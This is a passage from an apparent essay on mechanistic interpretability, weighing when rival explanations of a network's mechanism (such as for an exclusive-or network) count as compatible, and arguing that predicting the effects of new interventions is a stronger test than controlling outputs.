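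Several explanations of the same network can be valid if they describe it at different levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this point about accounts based on neurons, features and circuits. The clock and pizza methods can likewise be different at one level and versions of the same algorithm at another.

Méloux and colleagues accept that such explanations can coexist, but they designed their experiments to rule this out by fixing both the behaviour and the level of description. They count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This standard seems too strict for formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. It is more reasonable for explanations that differ in location, because they would lead a researcher to edit different neurons.

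*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the definition of causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, so it does not capture how explanations vary in quality or completeness. Two incomplete accounts could each describe part of a mechanism without either meeting the definition.

A more pragmatic view is that an explanation only has to predict or control the model well enough for its purpose. On this view, whether the ambiguity in the exclusive-or network matters depends on what the researcher plans to do with the network. The two readings of its output neuron are equally good for anyone who only runs the network normally, but not for someone who edits it to set both r and s to 0.

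Controlling a model's answers is a weaker test of an explanation than predicting them, because the control can come from the researcher's tool rather than the model. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to make even untrained models give the answers the algorithm required. A better test is whether the explanation predicts the effects of new kinds of interventions on new kinds of prompts without refitting the map.
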